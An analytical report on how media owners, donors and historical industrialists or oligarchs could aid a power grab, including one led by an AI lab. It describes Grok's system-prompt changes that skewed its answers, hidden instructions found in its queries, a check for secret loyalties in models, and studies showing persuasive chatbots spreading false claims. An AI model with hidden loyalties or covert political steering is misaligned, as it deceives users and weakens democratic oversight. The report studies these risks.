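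A state that complied with a power grab would have to do much more than give donors favourable policies. Legislators can vote for lower taxes or lighter regulation and still refuse to let a president ignore a court. A donor's money would have bought something useful to a power grab if, for example, defence officials agreed to the donor's request to exempt a lab's models from a check for secret loyalties, and their superiors then punished the staff who objected.

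## What owners of social platforms and media can add

The owner of a social platform or television network already has an audience and can influence what it sees every day, whereas a donor has to keep buying advertisements to get voters' attention. How useful this is to a lab's leader would depend on how much the owner can change what people believe and do, and on whether the lab could reach the same people itself.

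### Who has both an audience and a link to AI

Musk merged xAI with X in March 2025, then merged the combined company with SpaceX in 2026. Grok, xAI's assistant, searches X for its answers and replies to users there. Musk holds most of SpaceX's votes, so he can order changes to both X and Grok.

TikTok's American business has belonged to a joint venture since January 2026. Oracle, Silver Lake (an investment firm) and MGX (an Emirati fund) each own 15%, and ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, kept 19.9%, according to Fortune (2025). Affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors own 30.1%. Oracle is also one of OpenAI's largest suppliers of computing power, and MGX has invested in OpenAI.

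But Oracle can't simply tell TikTok what to show. According to an internal memo described in Axios' *Scoop* (2025), the joint venture itself moderates content and retrains the recommendation algorithm on American data. Oracle stores the data and checks that the venture complies with its security terms.

Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, backs Trump financially and advises him on AI, according to Michigan Public (2026). His son David runs Skydance, which acquired CBS in 2025 and CNN in October 2026. Larry agreed to guarantee billions of dollars for the takeover of CNN's parent company, according to Fischer's *Paramount closes historic $110B deal for Warner Bros. Discovery to create Skydance* (2026). But David controls the family's votes, according to a filing described in the Los Angeles Times' *David Ellison, not Larry, to control family’s Paramount stake after deal* (2024).

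Outside investors gained little control in this case too. Foreign funders were due to own 49.5% of Skydance's equity, according to Axios' *Paramount Skydance details foreign funding for Warner Bros. Discovery deal* (2026), but the Gulf states' funds, which accounted for most of that, agreed to forgo voting control. Dark Horizons' *Middle East Funds Set Big Paramount-Warners Stake* reports that the Ellisons and their partner RedBird kept all the voting shares.

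| Owner | Audience | Link to AI | What the owner can direct | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | X | Controls xAI; supplies Anthropic | Ranking and moderation on X; Grok's instructions | Users and advertisers can leave; European platform rules |
| Oracle | TikTok's American users | Supplies OpenAI | Data storage and security audits | A 15% stake, and other investors on the board |
| David Ellison | CBS and CNN | Family fortune comes from Oracle | Budgets and senior appointments | An editorial oversight board; $87.5 billion of company debt |

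American law gives these owners a lot of freedom. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expression that the Constitution protects. Musk could probably favour one candidate's posts without breaking any law, unless he did so under an arrangement that counted as an illegal campaign contribution.

Skydance has accepted some limits on its control of news. To settle a lawsuit by 12 states, it agreed to create a board of five experienced journalists to resolve disputes between its newsrooms and its management. But Skydance's directors, chaired by Ellison, will appoint the five and can remove them for cause (Grantham-Philips, *CNN now has a new owner*, 2026). Ellison has promised to leave editorial decisions to the networks' editors (Knapp, *David Ellison Insists Corporate Will Stay Out of CNN, CBS News Editorial*, 2026). J. Christopher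 Hamilton of Syracuse University told Grantham-Philips that an owner can change a newsroom gradually through its budget and staffing, without telling an editor which stories to cover.

The Ellisons have interests in computing, television and a social platform, an unusually broad set of complementary assets. But these assets are spread across three companies with separate boards, and there is no public evidence that anyone has used them together to help a lab.

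Owning news outlets can also make a patron easier for a president to pressure. In 2025, Paramount, then CBS's owner, agreed to pay Trump $16 million to settle a lawsuit over an interview on *60 Minutes*. Federal regulators approved Skydance's takeover of Paramount a few weeks later. An owner who needs a government's permission for a deal has a reason not to offend it, though the timing doesn't prove that the payment bought the approval.

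### Changing which posts people see

Musk has intervened in X's ranking for his own benefit. In February 2023, one of his posts about the Super Bowl drew less attention than President Biden's. Engineers then changed the algorithm to boost Musk's posts by a factor of 1,000, according to the technology newsletter Platformer.

The best evidence on how X's ranking affects political opinions comes from an experiment later that year. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 active American users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one, assigned at random. Opinions changed only among the roughly 1,200 users who had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

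Among these users, switching to the algorithm raised the share who considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable from 19.6% to 25.2%. It also made them 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Across all the questions on policy and current events, opinion moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, roughly enough to move someone from the median to the 55th percentile. Party allegiance didn't change.

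Switching people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no detectable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing on the chronological feed. A regulator who forced a platform to restore a neutral feed might therefore undo very little of the owner's earlier influence.

The experiment doesn't show that Musk tilted the feed on purpose. It took place about a year before he endorsed Trump, and earlier research had found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content under its previous owners. An owner who set out to change opinions might have a larger effect.

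In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to give more than 20,000 users on each of Facebook and Instagram a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election. Users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change. Ranking may still have influenced their attitudes when they first started using the algorithmic feed. The experiments only tested switching the algorithm off, which had no effect on attitudes on X either.

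A candidate who is going to lose an election by 1.5 percentage points would draw level if 0.75% of voters switched sides. If a fifth of voters use a platform, its owner would have to change the votes of 3.75% of those users to achieve this. No experiment has shown that ranking posts differently can change that large a share of users' votes.

### Changing what an assistant says

An assistant's developer can change its political answers by rewriting its *system prompt*, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Grok provides the clearest examples, including two from July 2025 that are described in Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025):

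| Date in 2025 | What happened | xAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| February | Users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation | An employee added it without approval |
| May | Grok raised claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions | Someone made an unauthorised change to its system prompt |
| Early July | Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler" | An update had made it imitate users' posts, including extremist ones |
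| Mid-July | Grok looked up Musk's posts before answering controversial questions | The model had inferred that it should match its company's views |

If xAI's explanations are accurate, Musk ordered none of these changes. They are still worrying, because a single employee could alter the political answers that millions of people received. A patron might need to win over only one such person. But all four problems were so crude that users noticed them quickly, and xAI soon fixed them.

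Subtler changes to a chatbot's answers are harder to notice. In July 2025, Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day Grok named low birth rates instead. *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (New York Times, 2025) tested successive versions of Grok on 41 political questions. Between May and 11 July, its answers to more than half of the questions moved to the right.

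A model's political lean doesn't prove that its owner ordered it, though. Before the 2026 midterms, the research studio Convovo asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races. Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and an OpenAI model chose the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). OpenAI objected that Convovo had used OpenAI's developer interface, and that ChatGPT users would see something different.

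Much of Grok's lean may have come from the websites it found. It consulted X for 41% of its answers and a Christian conservative voter guide for 39%. Without access to the web, it refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). However, Convovo found hidden instructions in some of Grok's queries. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts after the incident in May 2025, but publishing them is a weak safeguard if the model also receives instructions that outsiders can't see.

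Chatbots can be quite persuasive when a developer tells them to be. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported one of the 2024 presidential candidates. The version supporting Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a campaign advertisement. The version supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the effect was around 10 points.

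In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more effective, and better instructions made it up to 27% more effective. The most persuasive versions also tended to make more false claims.

People in both studies were paid to discuss politics with a chatbot, which few would otherwise do at such length. But if the results hold in ordinary use, media owners would be less valuable to a lab's leader, because the lab can use training and instructions to shape what its models tell users. A platform owner without a model has no equivalent way to influence people.

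### Using people's data

A platform's records could help a plotter choose whom to persuade, though perhaps not much. Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring a chatbot's arguments to personal information about the listener made them only slightly more persuasive.

The records would be more dangerous if used to find opponents. In 2022, ByteDance admitted that employees had used TikTok data to look for journalists' sources. They had checked reporters' IP addresses to see whether any had been near a ByteDance colleague suspected of leaking. They didn't find the leakers, and ByteDance dismissed four people over the search. Someone attempting a power grab could use the same method to find out which officials were meeting to organise resistance.

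AI labs also have intimate data, since people tell assistants about their work, health and beliefs. But a lab usually has much less data than a social platform on who talks to whom. Oracle stores TikTok's records, but storing them doesn't entitle it to search them, so its position is weaker than it looks.

### Withholding coverage

The largest measured effect of a single outlet comes from Russia's 1999 parliamentary election. NTV, which the state seized two years later, was then the only national television channel independent of the government, and about three-quarters of the population could receive it. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, 2011) compared places that had the signal with otherwise similar places that didn't. NTV reduced the government party's vote share by 8.9 percentage points and raised the main opposition parties'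 combined share by 6.3.

Those effects are far larger than the ones on X. Voters had little experience of the government's party, which was only a few months old, and no other national channel offered an independent view. Silencing the last independent broadcaster could therefore have a much larger effect than silencing one of many. Even Alfred Hugenberg, a powerful press owner in Weimar Germany, had competitors, and so does Skydance.

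Changes in opinion may also be the wrong thing to measure in a coup, when people most need to know whether others are resisting. In *Social Media and Protest Participation* (2020), Enikolopov, Petrova and Alexey Makarin studied the Russian social network VK during the protests of 2011 and found that 10% more VK users in a city meant about 19% more protesters. Using VK didn't make people more hostile to the government, so they concluded that VK had mainly made protests easier to organise.

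In Singh's account of coups, soldiers join the side they expect to win. A platform owner who hid news of strikes and mutinies for two days might therefore help plotters more than one who had praised the plotters for a year, because soldiers would see only the plotters' side. A president could shut down the internet instead, but that would alert everyone that something was wrong. The owner would also have to agree to hide the news, and owners can refuse such requests. VK's founder, Pavel Durov, publicly refused a request from Russia's security service to close protest groups.

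### Whether a lab could manage without the owner

Labs can already reach very large audiences themselves. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. A lab's leader who wanted to influence those users wouldn't have to share power with a media owner.

Most of those users aren't asking about politics, however. In a Pew survey published in October 2026, only 8% of Americans reported using chatbots for information about the elections. An assistant mostly answers the questions people ask it, while a feed or a news broadcast can show a story to people who weren't looking for it. A network such as CNN can also give a lab's claims some added credibility because viewers see it as independent, at least until they conclude that it speaks for the lab.

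Audiences can leave if an owner is too heavy-handed. Bluesky, a rival to X, grew from about 13 million users to more than 20 million in the weeks around the 2024 election. But many people stayed on X, and Gauthier and colleagues note that X stood out among social networks that year as a place people went for politics. Leaving is also slow, because people have to bring their contacts with them. A plotter who needed to control the news for only a weekend wouldn't have to worry much about users leaving afterwards.

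A media owner would probably be a minor ally to a lab's leader in ordinary politics, where rival outlets limit any one owner's influence. The owner could matter much more during a seizure of power, especially if the owners of several large platforms cooperated. A head of state might value that help even more than a lab's leader would, because most heads of state don't control an AI assistant that hundreds of millions of people use.

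Researchers could use TikTok's change of ownership to test how much owners influence what people see. They could compare American users' feeds before and after January 2026 with those of Canadian users, whose feeds the joint venture doesn't run. If posts critical of Oracle or OpenAI became rarer only in the United States, researchers would have reason to suspect the new owners. Retraining the algorithm might have had that effect by accident, so they would also need the engineers' instructions and messages. Testing whether an AI lab needs a platform or media owner's help would take a different experiment. People would receive the same news through a feed, a broadcast or an AI assistant during their normal use, and researchers would record how they voted or whether they joined a protest.

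## German and Italian industrialists and the fascist seizures of power

Germany and Italy are the best-studied cases of rich people backing leaders who later destroyed a democracy. Some industrialists, bankers and landowners gave Hitler and Mussolini money, political support or both. Historians disagree about how much this mattered in Germany, where the best-documented corporate donations came after Hitler became chancellor. The evidence is clearer in Italy, where landowners paid armed squads to attack their opponents before Mussolini took power.

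### What German business leaders did, and when

The Nazi party's share of the vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37% in July 1932, which made it the largest party in parliament. Hitler insisted on becoming chancellor, but President Paul von Hindenburg refused to appoint him. The party lost 34 seats in the November 1932 election, and many people thought the danger had passed.

| Date | Event | What business leaders contributed |
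|---|---|---|
| 19 November 1932 | Nineteen industrialists, bankers and landowners petition Hindenburg to make Hitler chancellor | Political support |
| 4 January 1933 | Hitler meets Franz von Papen, a former chancellor, in Cologne | The banker Kurt von Schröder lends his house |
| **30 January 1933** | **Hindenburg appoints Hitler chancellor** | |
| 20 February 1933 | Hitler and Hermann Göring meet about 25 industrialists in Berlin | A campaign fund of 3 million Reichsmarks |
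| 5 March 1933 | The Nazis win 44% of the vote | |
| 23 March 1933 | Parliament passes the Enabling Act, which lets Hitler's government make laws without it | |

The petition didn't succeed immediately. Two weeks later, Hindenburg appointed General Kurt von Schleicher chancellor instead. The petition also lacked unanimous business support. When its organisers sought signatures in Hamburg, executives of the city's main shipping firms refused, according to Thomas Ferguson and Hans-Joachim Voth's *Betting on Hitler* (2008).

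Schröder's help was probably more useful, because Papen had influence with Hindenburg and became vice-chancellor in the government that he and Hitler negotiated that month. But Schröder mainly gave them a private place to talk, and the meeting did not stay secret because a reporter was waiting outside.

Hitler was already chancellor when the 3 million Reichsmarks came, but the money helped him become a dictator. In February his cabinet contained only two other Nazis, and he had no majority in parliament. Göring told the industrialists that the coming election would surely be the last for ten years, and probably for a hundred, so they had good reason to know that this wasn't an ordinary campaign. Surviving records show contributions of about 2.1 million Reichsmarks. The chemical company IG Farben apparently gave the most, at 400,000.

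It is hard to say how much the money affected the election on 5 March. Göring also controlled the police in Prussia, Germany's largest state. After a fire at the parliament building on 27 February, the government suspended civil liberties and cracked down on the Communists. The Nazis might have done as well with a smaller campaign if they had still controlled the police.

### How much business gave before 1933

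After the Second World War, many historians assumed that big companies had paid for Hitler's rise. The American historian Henry Turner challenged this in *German Big Business and the Rise of Hitler* (1985). He argued that only a handful of prominent business leaders made substantial donations before 1933, and that the party raised most of its own money. Companies that did give often supported several right-wing parties as a hedge. In a passage quoted by The New York Review of Books, Turner wrote that only "gross distortion" could give big business a major role in the Weimar Republic's fall.

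Most wealthy industrialists in the 1920s preferred openly pro-business conservative parties (Salon, 2025). The steel heir Fritz Thyssen was the best-known exception. By his own account, as told in Time's *The Man Who Was Wrong*, he gave about 100,000 gold marks in 1923 towards a coup Hitler was planning with General Erich Ludendorff. He later arranged a bank loan for the party's Munich headquarters, repaid most of it himself, and paid to enlarge Göring's apartment.

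Turner's view became the consensus, but Schoenbach has recently challenged it in *Hitler and the German Coal Industrialists*. Schoenbach argues that coal companies played a key role in financing the Nazis between 1926 and 1933, and that Turner missed this partly because he couldn't see some of the archives. In a shorter article, *The German Coal Industry and the Rise of Hitler*, Schoenbach accepts that most historians still disagree.

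New evidence of payments would show that Turner underestimated how much the coal owners gave, but it wouldn't be enough to show that they decided the outcome. By 1931 the party could also spend the dues and donations of its 800,000 members, so Schoenbach would need to show that it would have been much weaker without the coal money.

### Abraham's argument and the disputed letters

Business could also have helped bring down the republic without giving Hitler much money. That is roughly the argument of *The Collapse of the Weimar Republic*, a Marxist account by the historian David Abraham, published in 1981 and again in 2025.

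Abraham's account begins with a compromise between export industries and organised labour, which held between 1925 and 1930. Workers got social benefits, and exporters got industrial peace and better relations with other countries. Then the Depression hit, American loans stopped and world trade shrank. Power within German business shifted towards heavy industry, which thought the compromise cost too much. After 1931, no government could both win popular support and give heavy industry what it wanted. By mid-1932, in Abraham's view, most leading industrialists saw no acceptable alternative to the Nazis, though they hadn't made the party popular and many had doubts about it.

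The debate about this argument soon turned to Abraham's sources. Turner (1985) published translations of three letters that Abraham had quoted in his book. In Abraham's version, Hjalmar Schacht, a former head of the central bank, told the industrialist Paul Reusch that "we should contribute to" the Nazis. Schacht had actually proposed hiring an economist, for about 15,000 marks a year, "to prevent mischief" by developing a Nazi economic programme that business could accept.

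Abraham also quoted Reusch as replying that he was in "complete sympathy" with the Nazis. Reusch's reply endorsed Schacht's plan and mentioned a two-hour conversation with Hitler, but it didn't contain that phrase. Abraham explained that he had taken notes in a hurry and mixed up two letters. The phrase came from a letter Reusch wrote six months later, in which he complained that the Nazis had disappointed him after he had been in complete sympathy with them.

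Abraham made many other mistakes. According to the Claremont Review of Books, which is openly hostile to Marxist history, he attributed one letter to a man who had been dead for five months. Gerald Feldman, a historian who had recommended the manuscript for publication, accused Abraham of inventing evidence. Abraham called his errors "inexcusable" but denied making anything up, and said that correcting many of them strengthened his case. His defenders thought two senior professors were trying to destroy a young Marxist's career, a view that Historical Materialism's *Abraham's exile* presents sympathetically.

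The corrected letters still support part of what Abraham claimed. By June 1932, Schacht had commitments from eight people, including himself and Reusch, to pay 3,000 marks each for a confidential office. It would draft economic policies and stay in touch with two of Hitler's representatives, because Schacht expected the Nazis to have a decisive influence on the next government. The businessmen were preparing to live with the Nazis and hoped to moderate them. But the total was only 24,000 marks, less than 1% of the fund announced the following February, and it paid for the office rather than the party.

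Abraham's book is therefore a poor guide to what particular industrialists thought. His broader argument doesn't depend on these letters, but it needs support from historians who have handled the documents more carefully.

### What a connection was worth to investors

Ferguson and Voth instead examined how much investors would pay for shares in companies with Nazi connections, using prices for 751 companies on the Berlin stock exchange. They counted a company as connected if one of its executives or supervisory directors had given money to the party, Hitler or Göring, or had supported the Nazis politically, for example by signing the petition. About one company in seven was connected, but these companies tended to be large and made up more than half of the sample's market value.

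Ferguson and Voth then compared share prices on about 10 January 1933, when few people expected Hitler to become chancellor, with prices on about 10 March, just after the election. Shares in connected companies rose by 7.2% and shares in the others by 0.2%. After adjusting for differences such as size and dividends, they estimated the advantage at 5% to 8%. In the two months before this period, the two groups had performed about equally well.

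Most of the gap opened after 10 February. Investors apparently waited to see whether Hitler's government would last, then decided that friends of the Nazis would do well under it.

This is good evidence that investors expected the connections to be profitable, but it isn't evidence that the companies put Hitler in power. They could have profited from backing him without affecting whether he won.

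The study also can't prove that the connections raised the share prices. Companies that could make weapons were more likely to have Nazi ties, and whomever they had supported, they could expect orders from a government that wanted to rearm. Ferguson and Voth tested for this with an army list of companies important to arms production, and the advantage stayed at about 8%. Comparing companies of similar size, in similar industries and regions, gave a similar result. But connected companies could still have differed from the others in ways that nobody recorded.

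Their definition of a connection is also broad. German businessmen often sat on several boards, so a company could count as connected because of one director, even if it had given the Nazis nothing. Some directors' only known link was attending the meeting on 20 February, about two-thirds of the way through the period. Leaving out companies connected only through that meeting reduces the advantage to 6.5%. Several companies from the Ruhr, the centre of coal and steel, are missing from the data.

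Ferguson and Voth estimate that IG Farben's Nazi connection accounted for 86 million Reichsmarks of the rise in its market value, more than 200 times its donation in February. That figure reflects investors' guesses about future profits, not money the donation earned, and Ferguson and Voth leave open how many connections turned out to be valuable. If the return had been both obvious and available to everyone, many more companies would have donated. Ferguson and Voth suggest that more didn't because Hitler's success surprised businessmen, because some disliked his party too much to give, or because the Nazis asked only those they thought sympathetic.

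### Italian landowners and the squads

Mussolini's movement won no seats in Italy's 1919 election, and most of its local branches soon closed. The Socialists became the largest party in parliament, with 32% of the vote, and their leaders wanted a revolution like Russia's. In September 1920 workers occupied factories across the country, and by the end of the year the Socialists controlled about 2,100 town councils, up from 300. Landowners feared losing their land.

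Many of them turned to the Fascists. Squads of Blackshirts, organised in the cities, drove into the countryside to beat and kill Socialists and union members. They got weapons from local landowners' associations and army depots. In February 1921, the government's representative in Pavia reported that the landowners' association there was giving the Fascists a lot of money in return for protection against strikes. In Monza, a retired general offered industrialists the services of squads of former shock troops, and they gave him thousands of lire, according to a historian quoted in Acemoglu and colleagues' 2020 draft study of Fascism's rise. There is much less direct evidence that businessmen in Germany paid for violence before 1933.

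*War, Socialism, and the Rise of Fascism* (Acemoglu, De Feo and colleagues, 2022) tests whether fear of socialism drove support for the Fascists. Simply comparing Socialist towns with other towns would be misleading, because a town with many committed left-wingers had fewer people who might vote Fascist. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore needed a factor that had raised the Socialist vote for reasons unrelated to a town's earlier politics.

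Deaths in the First World War offer a way to test whether the rise in Socialist support led to Fascist activity. The Socialists had opposed the war, and towns that lost a larger share of their men as foot soldiers gave the party more votes in 1919. Before the war, these towns had been similar to the others in politics, economy and population. If they later also saw more Fascist activity, the rise in Socialist support was probably the cause.

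In a study of 5,775 Italian towns, Acemoglu and colleagues link the surge in Socialist support after World War I to most of the Fascist violence of the early 1920s and to about a quarter of the rise in the Fascist vote between 1919 and 1924. Most of the new Fascist voters they could trace had previously supported Catholic or traditional right-wing parties.

A Socialist surge led to more violence and more Fascist branches where landowners had an association. Large donations to the Fascists were also more likely where a surge coincided with a strong local economic elite. Acemoglu and colleagues are more cautious about these results, because landowners didn't form associations at random and may have organised where conflict was already worst. But the reports from Pavia and elsewhere describe the payments and what the landowners got for them, so it is reasonable to think that their money made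 the squads stronger.

Landowners helped to pay for the Blackshirt squads, but their money didn't put Mussolini in office by itself. The squads attacked Socialist councils until officials, who could have protected the councils, dissolved them instead. In October 1922 about 25,000 Blackshirts marched on Rome. The regular army could probably have beaten them, and the prime minister wanted to send troops, but the king refused and asked Mussolini to form a government.

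### What happened to the backers

Some backers of the dictators lost their political influence, and a few also lost their fortunes. But many companies lost little or nothing for years.

Alfred Hugenberg, one of Germany's richest men, owned newspapers, a news agency and a film company, and led a conservative party. In January 1933 he gave Hitler his party's support in exchange for a place in the cabinet. Ryback's *The Oligarchs Who Came to Regret Supporting Hitler* recounts that a close associate had warned him he would end up "running through the ministry gardens" in his underwear to escape arrest. At first, Hugenberg looked powerful. He took charge of economic and agricultural policy, and one magazine called the government "Hitler, Hugenberg & Co."

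Hugenberg's power came from his party's votes. After the March election, the Nazis had 288 of 647 seats, 36 short of a majority, so Hitler still needed him. That changed when Hugenberg's party voted for the Enabling Act, which freed Hitler from needing a majority. No court could have made Hitler keep his side of their bargain. Hugenberg resigned under pressure that June, and his party dissolved itself.

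But Hugenberg stayed rich. The regime took over his news agency and gradually bought out the rest of his media business, so he lost the assets that could have influenced public opinion. He received valuable industrial shares in return, which let him keep much of what those assets were worth.

Thyssen lost far more. He broke publicly with Hitler over the war in 1939 and fled to Switzerland, and the regime confiscated his property. He later went to France, where the authorities arrested him and handed him over to Germany. In September 1942 Reuters reported that the Gestapo was holding him, according to Defense Media Network's *The Faustian Bargain*. Despite his early financial support for Hitler, he spent the last years of the war in concentration camps.

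Large companies did much better, at least until Germany began to lose the war. The government abolished independent trade unions in May 1933, then placed enormous orders for weapons. IG Farben, Krupp and Friedrich Flick's steel group profited from rearmament and later from forced labour. After the war, American judges at Nuremberg convicted Flick, Alfried Krupp and several IG Farben executives.

Companies could benefit without having backed Hitler early. Gustav Krupp, Alfried's father, hadn't belonged to the most uncompromising group of Ruhr industrialists in the 1920s, according to *Path Dependence*, a study of business in that period. But in June 1933 he helped set up a permanent fund through which companies gave money to the Nazis. The regime needed Krupp's factories regardless of his earlier politics.

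Companies paid about 700 million Reichsmarks into the fund by 1945, more than 200 times the target set at Göring's house. The payments were voluntary at first, but some companies later had little choice. Industry also lost its independent voice when its main association effectively ceased to exist within months of Hitler's appointment (Phenomenal World, 2022). Although companies could still make a great deal of money, they could no longer threaten to support someone else.

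Italian landowners also got much of what they had paid for. Mussolini's government dissolved the remaining Socialist councils and made strikes illegal in 1926. It also absorbed the Blackshirt squads into the state, so they no longer depended on landowners for money. But Mussolini banned the conservative parties that had worked with him, along with every other party. The damage may have outlasted him. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that where the Fascist vote had been 10 percentage points higher in 1924, centre-right parties did more than 4 points worse in elections from 1946 to 2018.

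## Russian oligarchs under Yeltsin and Putin

In the mid-1990s a few Russian businessmen lent money to Boris Yeltsin's government and took shares in some of the country's largest companies as security. They then helped Yeltsin win an election that most observers expected him to lose. Unlike Hitler's backers, they were supporting a sitting president rather than a newcomer. Within eight years, Yeltsin's successor, Vladimir Putin, had driven two of the businessmen who backed the campaign into exile and put another in prison. Those who kept their fortunes mostly stayed out of politics.

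Russians call such men *oligarchs*. *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (Guriev and Rachinsky, 2005) defines an oligarch as a businessman with enough resources to influence national politics.

### The loans-for-shares auctions

In 1995 the Russian government was desperate for money. By September it had raised only about $36 million of the $1.9 billion it had budgeted to get from privatisation, and parliament had banned the sale of its shares in oil companies. The banker Vladimir Potanin suggested a way round the ban, in which businessmen would lend the government money and hold shares as security. The scheme had four steps:

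1. The government chose the companies. It started with 43, but most of their managers got them excluded, and only 12 attracted bids.
2. In late 1995, bidders competed for the right to make each loan. The winners lent about $800 million in total and managed the shares in trust.
3. The government had until September 1996 to repay the loans. It didn't.
4. The lenders could then auction the shares and keep 30% of any profit. They usually sold the shares to themselves.

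The presidential election took place in June and July 1996, after the loans but before the sales. The Communist candidate, Gennady Zyuganov, was likely to cancel the deals if he won, so the lenders had a strong interest in defeating him.

The organisers rigged many of the auctions, often in favour of their own front companies. The auction for Surgutneftegaz, an oil company, took place in a remote Siberian town whose airport closed that day, and the company's pension fund won. More than once, a disqualified bidder tore open his envelope to reveal an offer tens or hundreds of millions of dollars higher than the winner's.

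Treisman (2010), in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, agrees that the auctions looked corrupt, but argues that critics exaggerated their scale. The shares were worth at most a tenth of a very small stock market. He also compares what the state received with the shares' market value in October 1995:

| Company | Winner | Stake | State received | Market value | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norilsk Nickel | Potanin | 38% | $230 million | $264 million | 13% |
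| Sibneft | Boris Berezovsky | 51% | $107 million | $128 million | 16% |
| Yukos | Mikhail Khodorkovsky | 45% | $160 million | $291 million | 45% |
| Surgutneftegaz | Its managers | 40% | $88 million | $288 million | 69% |
| LUKoil | Its managers | 5% | $41 million | $383 million | 89% |

Soviet-era managers got far larger discounts than the three outsiders, a total of $542 million compared with $185 million. Governments in other emerging markets typically sold shares at about 34% below the market price. The Russian buyers also took a large risk. The investor George Soros reportedly told an associate of Berezovsky that the Sibneft stake was "worth nothing" because the Communists would win and cancel the sales. Potanin has defended the scheme in similar terms, and Mining Journal's *There is a certain unfairness in treating those deals as evil* quotes him as saying it was "more complicated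 than that".

Treisman's comparison probably understates how cheap the shares were. Buyers normally pay more than the market price for a controlling stake, and the rejected bids suggest that somebody would have done so here, although some of those bidders may not have had the cash. But he is right that the risk was real. The shares were cheap largely because nobody could be sure the next government would let the buyers keep them.

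### The bankers and the 1996 election

In January 1996, fewer than one voter in ten planned to support Yeltsin. The next month, many Western executives at the World Economic Forum in Davos treated Zyuganov as Russia's likely next president. Berezovsky and Vladimir Gusinsky, a banker who owned the television channel NTV, had been bitter rivals, but at Davos they agreed to work together to re-elect Yeltsin. Other leading bankers joined them. They recruited Anatoly Chubais, whom Yeltsin had recently dismissed as deputy prime minister, and made an interest-free loan of about $3 million to a foundation he set up.

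In March the group warned Yeltsin that he would lose. His chief bodyguard, Alexander Korzhakov, wanted him to cancel or postpone the election. Yeltsin decided to go ahead and gave Chubais's team a leading part in the campaign.

The bankers also supported Yeltsin through television. Berezovsky had great influence over ORT, the channel with the largest audience, even though the state owned 51% of it. NTV's president, Igor Malashenko, joined Yeltsin's campaign while keeping his job there. When Yeltsin had a heart attack between the two rounds of voting, his campaign hid it and the main channels didn't report it.

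The legal spending limit was about $3 million, but most estimates of the campaign's actual spending start at around $100 million. In June, security officers caught two campaign workers leaving the government's headquarters with $500,000 in a photocopier paper box.

Yeltsin won the first round by 35% to Zyuganov's 32%, and the second by 54.4% to 40.7%.

### Whether the bankers decided the result

Yegor Gaidar, a former prime minister, thought that without loans for shares Zyuganov might have been unbeatable. Yeltsin's recovery was remarkable and followed the bankers' intervention, but he also had the advantages of office. He paid overdue wages, dismissed unpopular officials and promised money for popular causes, and he already controlled the other national television channel. Many voters who disliked him feared a return to communism more.

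About five million people, roughly one voter in 15, would have had to switch from Yeltsin to Zyuganov to reverse the result. Television could conceivably have swayed that many voters, given how strongly NTV influenced the 1999 parliamentary election, but voters knew Yeltsin far better than they knew the new parties of 1999.

Treisman doubts that the government had to give the bankers shares to get their help, since they had plenty of other reasons to fear the Communists. Gusinsky won nothing in the auctions, yet he still used his television network, NTV, to support Yeltsin. According to the journalist David Hoffman, whom Treisman cites, the oligarchs may have made a profit on the campaign because the government sold them bonds cheaply. If so, much of the money they contributed came from the state, and they mainly added organisation, television and a way round the spending limit.

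The government could have repaid the loans after the election and sold the shares for more. Treisman guesses that it didn't because Yeltsin needed heart surgery and his officials were afraid of a fight with the lenders. The government made Potanin, one of the lenders, a deputy prime minister instead.

### How powerful the oligarchs became

Berezovsky claimed in 1996 that he and six other bankers controlled half of Russia's economy. Treisman puts the revenue of their main industrial companies at about 6% of GDP, and thinks even a generous estimate of all their holdings would not exceed 15%. Bankers had reason to repeat Berezovsky's figure because it impressed investors, and journalists because it made a good story.

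The bankers also lost most of their main political fights. The alliance they had formed at Davos broke up after little more than a year, when Potanin outbid Gusinsky's side in 1997 for a stake in the telephone company Svyazinvest. Gusinsky and Berezovsky had expected the government to favour Gusinsky, and they used their newspapers and television channels to attack the ministers responsible for the sale.

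The oligarchs' economic power grew later. By 2003, according to Guriev and Rachinsky, 22 business groups accounted for 39% of sales in a World Bank sample of about 1,700 large firms. These groups had 72% of sales in oil and 80% in aluminium. Most of their owners had not made their fortunes through loans for shares. The state still controlled the gas monopoly Gazprom and most of the electricity industry, so it had large companies that could take over an oligarch's business.

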